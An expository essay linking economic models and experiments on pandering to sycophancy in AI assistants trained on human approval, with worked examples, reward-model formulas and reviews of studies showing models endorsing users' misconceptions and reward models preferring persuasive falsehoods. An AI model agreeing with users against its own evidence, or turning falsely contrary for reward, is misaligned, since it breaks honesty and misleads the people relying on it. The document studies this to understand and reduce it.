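Everyone knew that blue cores were more common, making up 60% of the total in some rounds and 80% in others. Reporters had to report a blue shell as blue. Before seeing the shell, they decided only whether to report an orange one honestly or call it blue.

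A shell matches its core 75% of the time overall. If the prior probability of a blue core is 60%, seeing an orange shell raises the probability of an orange core to 67%. If the prior is 80%, an orange shell raises it to only 43%, so blue is still more likely. In theory, honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium only with the weaker prior. Even then, there is another equilibrium in which every reporter says "blue".

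The experiment had 94 participants. Once they had some practice, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time with the weaker prior and 37% of the time with the stronger one. The theory predicts this drop, but reporters were dishonest more often than it requires. With the weaker prior, calling an orange shell blue is pandering, because the reporter's own evidence favours orange. Reporters planned to do it half the time, although the evaluators' actual estimates made honesty worth about 2 cents more per orange shell.

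Individual reporters varied widely around the averages. With both priors, about 41% mostly called everything blue and 30% were mostly honest. Only 15% were honest with the weaker prior and said "blue" with the stronger one, as the theory recommends for a reporter facing a trusting evaluator.

The evaluators ranked the four possible outcomes sensibly. The table compares their average estimates with those of an ideal evaluator who knows how often reporters are honest.

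| Report and core | Average estimate, 60% blue | Ideal, 60% blue | Average estimate, 80% blue | Ideal, 80% blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", core blue | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| "Blue", core orange | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| "Orange", core blue | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| "Orange", core orange | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |

Evaluators' biggest error about pandering is in the second row. Many reporters say "blue" whatever they see, so a mistaken "blue" shouldn't count for much against a reporter, who may have seen a perfectly informative orange shell and hidden it. Evaluators treated the mistake as a sign of poor evidence, and did so most when dishonesty was most common. Their estimates imply that the typical evaluator thought reporters were honest 50% of the time with the weaker prior and 65% with the stronger one. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave like this if they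 mistook accurate reports for honest ones.

This error made pandering less profitable. With the stronger prior, calling an orange shell blue would have been worth about 22 cents with an ideal evaluator. With real evaluators it was still worth about 10 cents. The gain was smaller partly because they punished a mistaken "blue" too harshly and partly because they were too lenient about a mistaken "orange".

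In further sessions, computer programs replaced the human evaluators. One program always treated reporters as honest. With the weaker prior, the 47 people who faced it chose the honest plan about 66% of the time, but with the stronger prior they were no more honest than in the earlier sessions. Another program started with no fixed assumption about reporters' honesty and updated from their reports. The 48 people who faced it behaved much as they would have with human evaluators. Reporters can evidently learn when honesty is the better strategy if the evaluator's trust is constant, but they find it harder when the evaluator is also learning from their behavior.

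### Politicians who mostly followed their own preferences

*An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014) tested Maskin and Tirole's model in the case where voters get no feedback before the election. In the main experiment, 110 participants each played up to 15 rounds as a politician and 15 as a voter, changing partners between rounds. The popular policy had a 60% chance of being right, and a politician had an 80% chance of being congruent. The politician knew which policy was right and whether they were congruent, while the voter saw only the policy the politician chose.

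In most sessions, a politician earned 25 points for choosing the policy he preferred and 175 for being re-elected. In the others, he earned 50 and 150. Re-election was therefore worth seven times as much as choosing the preferred policy in the first case and three times as much in the second, and the theory predicts that every politician will choose the popular policy every time.

Voters re-elected 87% of the politicians who chose the popular policy and 55% of those who chose the unpopular one. But congruent politicians who knew the unpopular policy was right chose the popular one only 19% of the time.

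In the sessions with the smaller prize for re-election, not pandering was good judgement, because voters were so forgiving that pandering earned an average of 129 points and following one's own preference earned 134. In the sessions with the larger prize, pandering earned about 150 and following one's preference about 123, yet most politicians still didn't pander. They pandered more with practice, and the rate for congruent politicians in those sessions rose from 11% in the early rounds to 25% in the late ones. Over the same period, the share of voters who re-elected a politician after an unpopular choice fell from 63% to 47%. Thirty rounds may have been too few for people to reach the equilibrium. However, Woon estimated that even a politician whose own experience showed the largest possible advantage from pandering had only a 56% chance of doing it.

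Here too, people differed a great deal. When playing politicians, 59% never pandered, while 18% did so at least half the time. Afterwards, Woon asked everyone how they had made their decisions. The few who could explain why the popular policy helped a politician's chances had pandered 48% of the time, compared with 15% for everyone else. This suggests that many of the others didn't see the opportunity, though an experienced politician or a consultant who has lost clients presumably would notice it.

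The voters had little reason to be stricter. Politicians' choices revealed little about their character, since both kinds of politician sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Given how politicians actually behaved, one who chose the popular policy had an 83% chance of being congruent, compared with 75% for one who chose the unpopular policy and 80% for a challenger. Electing a congruent politician was worth 100 points, so a voter who kept a politician after an unpopular choice gave up only about 5 points on average.

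Voters may also approach elections differently than the theory assumes. In theory, voters who care about the future should use an election to select the better candidate, even if they then can't credibly threaten to punish bad results. In an earlier experiment, Woon (2012, *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting*) found that voters tended to follow a simpler rule, judging politicians by past results. This rule can help only when a policy's results are visible before the election.

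At the end of the 2014 experiment, 92 participants chose which of three systems would determine a large bonus for them as voters. An official whom voters can't remove, the system Maskin and Tirole's analysis favours, was chosen by 39%. Another 30% chose elections, and 30% chose to decide policy themselves without knowing which policy was right. Given how participants had behaved in the experiment, voters could expect about 160 points with the unremovable official, 155 with elections and 120 if they decided policy themselves. More than half of those who chose to decide for themselves said they wanted control over the outcome. People may therefore be reluctant to give up the power to judge an expert, even when using it gains them nothing.

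### Committees with an audience

Experts often make decisions together, and their audience may see only the decision, the votes as well, or the whole discussion. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, compared these three conditions in an experiment with 132 students in Zurich. Committees of two had to decide whether a jar was blue or red, each equally likely. Each member had a 25% chance of being an expert, who knew the jar's colour. The others saw a ball whose colour matched the jar's only 55% of the time. The committee chose blue unless both members voted for red. An observer then learned the right answer and estimated how likely each member was to be an expert. The members' pay depended on those estimates.

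If the discussion is secret, the members should pool everything they know, because they share the credit. If the observer can follow the discussion, nobody should admit to having weak evidence. A member who changes his mind also reveals that he is not an expert, because an expert never needs to. The table gives the share of wrong decisions, with the predictions in brackets.

| What the observer sees | Jar is blue | Jar is red | All decisions |
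|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 28% (25%) | 26% (25%) | 27% (25%) |
| The decision and the votes | 16% (25%) | 46% (25%) | 31% (25%) |
| Everything, including the discussion | 16% (11%) | 51% (56%) | 33% (34%) |

The predictions were close to the results under full secrecy and full openness. Blue was the default when members couldn't agree, so openness led to more errors when the jar was red and fewer when it was blue. When the discussion was secret and only the decision became known, every non-expert deferred to a partner who reported the other colour and claimed to be an expert, compared with about 47% when everything was public. About half of the public claims to be an expert were false.

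The middle condition went wrong because 19% of experts lied to their partner about the colour of their ball. Fehrler and Hughes had expected members to share what they knew before they voted in public, but an expert whose vote is visible gains nothing by helping a colleague look equally well informed.

On average, observers overestimated members' chances of being experts, but their estimates moved in the right direction in response to information. When everything was public, they gave members who had voted for the wrong colour an average 15% chance of being an expert, although an expert had no reason to vote wrongly and almost never did. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that the observers may have been kind, since they were setting other people's pay, or unwilling to risk an extreme estimate. A non-expert who gave way to a supposed expert in public therefore lost only about 0.65 Swiss francs on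 average.

This experiment shows that concern for reputation can suppress information, but it doesn't test whether people echo an evaluator's opinion, because the observer had no reason to favour either colour. Members who wanted to look competent stuck to their own first statement. If a manager has already given his opinion, the same motive could make an analyst agree with him at first and then refuse to change her mind when better figures arrive.

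### Employees and their managers

There is little direct evidence on whether employees agree with their managers to gain rewards. In Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval's experiment, workers conformed more when the manager decided their pay than when chance did, and conforming generally helped them. They conformed less when changing an opinion cost money. Managers favoured workers who shared their opinions, even more so when workers could not change theirs, which suggests that managers partly discounted agreement that might be insincere.

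Robin and colleagues also tried two remedies: paying managers based on their workers' performance and giving managers a more accurate measure of that performance. Both made managers give more weight to performance, but neither stopped them from rewarding agreement. The experiment shows that employees will flatter for money. It doesn't show that they will hide bad trial figures, because the opinions concerned matters such as artistic taste, where a worker has no evidence to suppress.

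Woon repeated his experiment with the same rules and the larger prize, but changed the wording of the instructions. When they described a worker, a manager and a decision about whether to retain the worker, people pandered in 29% of the situations where they could. With politicians and voters the figure was 21%, and with "Player 1" and "Player 2" it was 15%. Under all three descriptions, the evaluators turned down about 45% of the people who made the unpopular choice, so the workers had no better reason to pander than the politicians did. The people playing workers may have brought the habit from real jobs. But the employment version involved only 48 people, most of them probably students, and it didn't measure how often real employees pander.

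Fehrler and Hughes describe a 2015 study in which Hansen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse transcripts of meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. After the meetings became more open to the public, discussions were more scripted, and younger members, who had more of their careers ahead of them, spoke more like the Chairman.

This fits the theory that people conform to protect their careers, but similar language doesn't prove that anyone hid a different opinion. Younger members may have prepared more carefully from the same staff papers, or copied the Chairman's way of talking while they learned the job. The committee's records also fit more than one theory. Fehrler and Hughes point out that two other groups of researchers used the same data to support different models of career concerns.

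### Presidents and judges

Canes-Wrone and Shotts (2004), in *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, compared US presidents' budget proposals with polls on whether the public wanted more or less spending on each issue. When an election was approaching, presidents with middling approval ratings were more likely than very popular or very unpopular ones to propose what the public favoured. This fits the prediction by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts that officials pander mainly in close races.

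Other explanations are possible. A president with middling ratings may need votes in Congress and offer popular spending to get them. Presidents can also change public opinion by campaigning for a proposal, and popular presidents probably do this more successfully. The data cover only a few presidents, so one unusual administration could affect the result. Canes-Wrone and Shotts also found that presidents followed opinion more closely on issues that people knew from everyday life. That could be sincere, since a president has good reason to take people's views seriously on subjects they know well.

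Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 Pennsylvania criminal cases from the 1990s. The state's trial judges serve ten-year terms, after which voters decide whether to keep them. Sentences became longer as a judge's next election approached. Huber and Gordon estimate that this added roughly 1,800 to 2,700 years of prison time in total, an average of about 1 to 1.5 months per case.

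Selection is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the pattern depends on how close a judge is to an election, not on whether the state elects judges. Prosecutors might still bring different cases or offer different plea bargains before an election. It is harder to tell whether the judges were pandering. If voters sincerely want longer sentences and know what that involves, a judge who gives in to them is being responsive, and is pandering only if the judge has seen evidence in court that would have changed the voters' minds. Huber and Gordon argue that voters are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too short than one that was too long. That would give judges a reason to be harsher than informed voters would want, but the sentencing records don't show what informed voters would have decided.

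Comparisons between states are harder to interpret. Besley and Payne (2003), in *Judicial Accountability and Economic Policy Outcomes*, found that workers filed fewer charges of employment discrimination in states that appointed judges than in states that elected them. Workers may expect elected judges to be more sympathetic because more voters are employees than employers. But elections may also select judges who would favour employees even if they never faced voters again. States that elect judges may have different industries, unions and discrimination laws. And more charges could mean that elected judges are protecting workers whom appointed judges would have failed, which would be a benefit of elections.

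### Predictions with support from both kinds of test

In both laboratory and field studies, people lean towards an evaluator's opinion when their reward depends on it. In the laboratory, some people suppress contrary evidence to do this, but many don't. The records of presidents and judges show that officials change their behaviour in the expected direction when the stakes are real, but these records can't show what evidence the officials ignored.

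The effect of a strong prior has support only from the laboratory, where reporters were less honest when 80% of the cores were blue. The idea that evaluators think better of an agent who makes the popular choice also has only laboratory support. Evaluators rewarded agreement in both Woon's experiment and Robin and colleagues', although Woon's voters did so less than the theory assumes.

Only field studies support the effect of close races, because none of these experiments varied the challenger's strength. The evidence on timing also comes from field studies, and the cause of the pattern is uncertain. It fits Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model, but voters with short memories would produce the same pattern, and so would judges who care more about an election next year than one nine years away.

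None of these studies tested for fake leadership or checked whether firms with more yes-men use weaker incentives. None of the experiments varied the feedback probability, which is the chance that the evaluator finds out who was right. The voters in Woon's 2014 experiment never learned the truth before they voted, and the evaluators in the other two reputation experiments always did. Comparing the experiments can't isolate the effect of feedback, because their rules and rewards also differ. Gentzkow and Shapiro's evidence on sports columnists suggests that quick feedback keeps people honest, but a direct test would have to repeat the same game and change only the feedback probability.

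## What the models predict for assistants trained on approval

A user describes a stain on his ceiling to an AI assistant and says he thinks it is only condensation. The assistant produces two answers, one agreeing with him and the other saying the roof is probably leaking. A rater who has never seen the ceiling picks the answer she prefers. The parts of the economic models have rough counterparts in training on such choices.

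| In the models | In training an assistant |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | The rater who compares answers, or a user who approves of one |
| Evaluator's opinion | What the rater believes is the right answer |
| Glimpse of that opinion | The view that the user states or implies in the prompt |
| Agent's own evidence | What the assistant would answer if the prompt showed no view |
| Pay or re-election | The reward model's score |
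| Feedback probability, f | The chance that the truth decides the score, because the rater looks it up or a program checks the answer |

As an invented example, suppose a rater who can't check prefers the agreeing answer 60% of the time, while one who learns the truth always picks the right answer. The assistant's evidence gives condensation, the agreeing answer, a 20% chance of being right. If raters learn the truth in a fraction f of comparisons, the agreeing answer wins 0.2f + 0.6(1 − f) of them, which is more than half when f is below 25%.

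### Where the match fails

Training can make an assistant agree more often even if it has no wish to please. If an assistant agrees with mistaken users in 30 answers out of 100, and training doubles the odds of agreement because agreeing answers score well, it will then agree in 46. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training this way, as a reweighting of answers the model could already give. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) instead models the assistant as an agent with a belief about how much agreement matters for its reward. Such an agent might stop agreeing when the user wouldn't see its answer, but the models in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's experiment didn't.

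In the office, the manager whose opinion employees echo also sets their pay, but AI developers often hire raters to judge answers to other people's questions. If the rater thinks the roof is leaking and the user doesn't, an answer that agrees with the user may well get a lower rating. Agreeing with the user then helps only if the user's view is a clue to the rater's, or if the rater likes answers that support the user even when she doesn't share his belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because they will reward answers that match their own misconceptions.

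Unlike a mayor who builds one wall for the whole town, an assistant answers millions of people separately. Training can therefore favour agreeing with each user, even when users disagree with each other. Du and colleagues point out that these exchanges rarely have witnesses, whereas coworkers can often see an employee flatter the boss. A user is unlikely to notice that the assistant told someone else the opposite.

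The models also assume that evaluators adjust, as the voters in the flood example did when pandering became more common. Meloso and colleagues' evaluators adjusted only partly. A fixed reward model gives an agreeing answer the same score however common such answers become, until the developer collects new judgements and refits it. Agreement could therefore become more common in an assistant than among people whose evaluators recognise pandering.

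### Other reasons to agree

An assistant might agree with users for reasons unrelated to approval, such as imitating human text, in which people often accept what others have just said. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested base models, which have had no training as assistants. All of them shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

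Imitation can also happen when developers train a model on example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three open models on three tests of sycophancy. After training on examples but before training on preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. But many of the examples came from other AI models that had been trained on preferences, so imitation may pass on a habit that approval first created.

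Learning to follow instructions may also make assistants pander, since an assistant that learns to do as users ask may treat their opinions as part of the request. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that instruction training increased models' agreement with users on questions without correct answers. All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested went along with users' claims more when users assigned a task than in conversation.

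Politeness can have the same effect, because a courteous answer protects the user's self-image and avoids correcting them. But politeness should mainly affect tone, since an assistant can say gently that the roof is leaking.

### 1. Agreement rises with how clearly the evaluator's view shows

This follows from Prendergast's model, where the analyst puts more weight on a signal of her manager's opinion when the signal is clearer. In the ceiling example, suppose the user only hints at his view, and the assistant guesses it correctly 75% of the time. An answer that follows the guess wins 55% of unchecked comparisons instead of 60%. Agreeing is the better strategy only if f is below 14%, compared with 25% when he states his view.

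The models predict that training on approval increases agreement with a plain statement more than agreement with a faint hint. Finding that assistants respond more to plain statements doesn't confirm this, because imitation, instruction-following and politeness would also produce that result. Yao and colleagues compared how much different claims, such as strongly and weakly worded ones, influenced base models and the released models trained from them. The order of influence was the same before and after training in 196 of 200 comparisons, but training widened the gaps between claims in several model families.

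Just naming an answer makes a model more likely to choose it. In the same tests, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B. A fair test has to subtract this effect.

The test also has to separate how clearly a user reveals his view from how confident he is in it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Don't Tell* that sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty users expressed. But a user who says "I'm quite sure it's condensation" reveals both his view and his confidence in it, and the third prediction covers confidence. The test would be better if it kept his confidence the same and varied how hard his view is for the assistant to discover.

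### 2. Agreement falls as the chance of feedback rises

The models by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, by Maskin and Tirole, and by Gentzkow and Shapiro, whose model is of newspapers, all predict this. Devdariani and Hirsch's work adds the condition that raters must also check answers that agree with the user. If raters check only answers that contradict the user, an assistant can avoid scrutiny by agreeing.

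A good test would change the reward and keep the questions the same. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a suitable design. The model receives a one-digit sum with a user's answer and must accept the answer as correct or reject it. Rejecting a wrong answer earns 1 and accepting it earns s, which represents the evaluator's suggestibility. Accepting a right answer earns 1, or s if that is higher, and rejecting it earns nothing. If s is 0, the model earns the most on average by accepting only answers that are more likely right than wrong. If s is 0.5, it should accept any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and if s is 1, it should accept everything. The prediction would fail if copies trained at these levels agreed with wrong answers equally often.

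Comparing topics is less useful. The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures from the AI developer Anthropic on conversations in which people asked its assistant Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 38% of those about spirituality, compared with 9% overall. Feedback on spiritual questions is rare, but evidence on them is also weak and people are more tactful about them, so explanations based on imitation or politeness would predict the same difference.

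Yang and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the prediction. The last stage of OLMo 3's training used rewards from automatic checks of correctness, and it raised agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 percentage points. These opinions concerned politics, philosophy and language research, where no program can check the answer, so f may have stayed at zero for them. The same stage also raised by about 4 points the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, which is harder to reconcile with the prediction. For another model, Tülu 3, that rate hardly changed.

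### 3. Agreement is strongest where the prior is firm and the assistant's evidence weak

Officials in Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model are more likely to ignore their evidence when it is poor, and advisers in Ottaviani and Sørensen's can't credibly contradict a listener who is nearly sure. If the evidence in the ceiling example put the chance of condensation at 40% instead of 20%, the assistant would do better by agreeing for any f up to 50%.

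Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that preference training can change little when a model is already nearly certain of its answer, because the model produces few answers that agree with the user for training to favour. With light training and the same difference in reward, the agreement rate of a model that corrects the user 99% of the time rises only about a twenty-fifth as much as that of a model that corrects the user half the time.

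The main alternative to pandering as an explanation is honest updating, since anyone with weak evidence should change their answer more easily. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same questions 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied, then suggested another wrong answer. On questions where a model's answer had never varied, the models switched 10% to 29% of the time on average, depending on the subject. Where the answer had varied, the rate was 11 to 28 points higher. This fits both pandering and honest updating. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how far agreement exceeds what the evidence supports, and whether training on approval increases that excess most for weakly held answers.

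Evidence that assistants give up firmly held answers as easily as loosely held ones would count against the prediction. Yao and colleagues found roughly this in released models from three families, which abandoned nearly all of their firmest correct answers when the user replied "I think the answer is X". A model from a fourth family, Qwen2.5, gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers. These models were smaller than most of those Guo and colleagues tested, and the prompt in Guo and colleagues' tests also explicitly offered the choice of keeping the original answer. A broad habit of giving way would explain the results from the three families better than the economic models do.

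### 4. Training rewards inferring the user's view over checking the facts

Prendergast's analyst gained more by studying her manager than by studying the launch, and Maskin and Tirole's mayor would pay for an opinion poll but not for an engineering study. To see when an assistant would also gain more from knowing the user's view than from knowing the facts, suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely to be right, and the user is right half the time. The rater behaves as before, and f is 10%. An assistant that knows only the user's view can win 59% of comparisons by agreeing, while one that knows only the facts can win 55% by being right. Knowing the facts becomes more valuable than knowing the user's view once f is above one in six. That threshold would be lower if raters could recognise a good answer without looking anything up.

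One could test this prediction by giving assistants a limited number of steps, which they could use either to read the user's earlier messages or to search for sources. If a copy trained on approval used no more steps on the user's messages than a copy trained on correct answers, that would count against the prediction. If it used more, that would be only weak support, because an assistant often has to know what the user believes to follow instructions well. Imitation also trains a model to infer a writer's views, because they help predict what comes next. Stronger support would come from an assistant that used its steps to learn the user's opinion even when the task didn't depend on it.

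### 5. An evaluator who understands the incentive gives agreement less credit

This comes from the equilibrium in Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model, where voters allow for pandering when they judge the popular choice. Suppose the user is 70% sure it is condensation, and the assistant's evidence is right 80% of the time. If the assistant always reports its evidence, its agreement should raise his confidence to 90%. If it also agrees half the time when its evidence is against condensation, its agreement should raise his confidence only to 78%. Disagreement should lower his confidence to 37% in both cases, because the assistant disagrees only when its evidence is against condensation.

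Some users know enough about training to make this adjustment. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user describes sycophancy as a side effect of training on human preferences, and others call it a deliberate business decision.

An experimenter could explain the incentive to half the users, then compare how much an answer changes each group's confidence. The prediction fails if agreement persuades both groups equally. If the explanation makes users distrust everything the assistant says, disagreement will also persuade them less, which the model doesn't predict. Accounts based on imitation or instruction-following don't predict how users judge answers. Users may also discount agreement as politeness, but both groups should do that.

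### 6. Rewards for surprising, correct answers can produce false contrariness

A developer who wants less sycophancy might give an assistant extra reward for correctly contradicting a user. Suppose wrong answers earn nothing, and the assistant's evidence gives the user a 70% chance of being right. Contradicting the user still has the higher expected reward if a correct contradiction earns more than 2.33 times as much as correct agreement. This resembles fake leadership in Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model, where a weak official chooses an unpopular policy because only its success could keep him in office.

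Tests in which the user is always wrong can't detect this fault, because an assistant that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) measures how accuracy changes when researchers instruct models not to be sycophantic and the user's belief is correct. On questions with no agreed answer, Botas and colleagues' score can still reveal contrariness, because it turns negative when a model's stated confidence moves away from the user's opinion.

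The prediction would be wrong if a large bonus for correct contradictions left assistants just as likely to agree with users who were right. Assistants could also become contrary because the developer told them to be critical, or because they imitated training examples from harsh reviewers, whereas politeness would make them more likely to agree.

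## Evidence from raters' choices and training experiments

If training on approval teaches assistants to agree, raters' choices should show some preference for agreement. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd-workers had judged for the AI developer Anthropic. They had a language model, GPT-4, compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive, or closer to the views the user had stated or implied. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features.

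The model correctly predicted 71% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a far larger reward model fitted to the same data. No single feature changed the chance that a worker would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Workers were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

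If two answers were otherwise alike, raters chose the one matching the user's views at most about 56% of the time. This is a weak preference, and part of it may come from a feature missing from the list of 23.

### Was the user right?

Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked whether raters also prefer agreement when the user is wrong. They examined three collections of preference data: HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which records the choices of annotators in five countries.

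A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported that claim. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human judges in 92% of the 299 examples checked.

| Preference data | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
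| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The gap varied widely with the kind of claim users made. When they made valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When they made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it was 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points, respectively.

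Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters generally reward flattery. That seems right for Community Alignment, but Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly in a case where it was usually a mistake. Those voters were also judging answers to their own questions, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia expect to produce the most sycophancy. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in questions, answers and instructions.

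Rewarding agreement with users who are right may also teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers, following an earlier experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the assistant confirmed it. The model then confirmed wrong answers as well. It learned from examples rather than from approval, but a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could also learn to favor agreement when the user is wrong.

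### Persuasive wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people and reward models would reject a well-written falsehood. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. To get a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, they generated 4,096 candidates and used a reward model to select the best.

The reward model used for Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who compared the falsehoods with explained corrections also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

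The workers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. Some of their wrong choices probably came from being persuaded rather than wanting to please anyone. Bare corrections may also have lost partly because they were short and unhelpful.

Sharma and colleagues then drew up to 32 answers per prompt from an earlier version of Claude and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's suggestion, and repeating the user's mistake. But repeating mistakes and giving kinder feedback on work the user liked both became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

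### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain mathematically why optimising for approval can increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others. Their starting model gives a range of answers to a prompt, some agreeing with the user's false view and some correcting it. Training raises the average score of the model's answers, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The weaker the penalty, the higher the optimisation pressure, β.

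The ideal solution to this problem has a simple form. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects him. The change in the agreement rate is

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have larger multipliers on average than correcting ones. Agreement rises in exactly that case.

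Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 55 times out of 100. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the usual kind, the gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, which here is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^5, or about 2.7.

A starting model that agrees with the false view 40% of the time has odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Training raises the odds to 1.82, an agreement rate of about 65%. If raters had preferred the correction 55 to 45, the same training would have lowered the rate to about 20%.

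| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 5 | After, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 86% |
| 40% | 45% | 65% | 97% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99.8% |

The first row shows how little a model that is sure of its own answer moves at moderate pressure. If only one answer in 100 agrees with the user, multiplying the odds by 2.7 still leaves fewer than three. The formula makes this explicit. If the starting model agrees at rate a, the change is

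a(1 − a)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers and M₀ the average for correcting ones. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.24 when a is 40% and about 0.01 when a is 1%.

The protection has limits, since even this confident model agrees 36% of the time when β is 20. It also depends on the model staying confident after the user gives an opinion. A model might answer a plain question correctly every time but lose confidence when the user suggests a different answer, and then a isn't small.

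### Average scores and extreme ones

In the example, all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another. Real scores vary, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that under light pressure only the averages matter. Agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher mean score than corrections. They call this the mean-gap condition.

Under heavy optimisation pressure, a few high-scoring answers can affect the agreement rate more than the average scores do. Suppose agreeing answers all score 0.2, while most corrections score 0 but one in 50 is so clear that it scores 1.5. Agreeing answers score higher on average, and at a β of 1 the agreement rate rises from 40% to 43%. At a β of 5, it falls to about 5%, because the excellent corrections now have multipliers of about 1,800. The agreement rate can rise instead if the rare high-scoring answers are persuasive falsehoods like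 those that Sharma and colleagues selected.

The mean gap comes from the raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia define rater bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, taken over pairs of such answers from the starting model. This average equals the mean gap if the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly. Otherwise, a large enough bias still guarantees that the gap favours agreement.

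A simple count of wins can favor agreement even when very light training would reduce it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, yet their average log-odds are −0.09, so very light training reduces agreement. At a β of 1, training instead increases agreement, from 40% to 47%, because it has by then almost eliminated the bad answers. The gaps in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data are therefore only a rough guide to what training on those data would do.

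Developers can also apply pressure without changing the model, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this best-of-N selection, the change in the agreement rate is

N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking matters here, so a tiny advantage can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction, a model that agrees 40% of the time will produce an agreeing winner 64% of the time when N is 2, and 98% of the time when N is 8. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

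### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured the gap using factual questions where a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models.

The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

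They then divided the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreeing with the user's mistake, and had a reward model choose the best of N answers from a different language model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the gap favoured it and less common on the others. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

This is good evidence for the step from scores to behaviour. It may also explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the amount of sycophancy a test shows would depend on how many prompts of each kind it includes. The evidence for the step from raters to scores is weaker, because the experiment used finished reward models and didn't measure the raters' own preferences. The gap could also partly reflect style. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and the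 instruction to support the user may have made one set sound warmer or more assertive.

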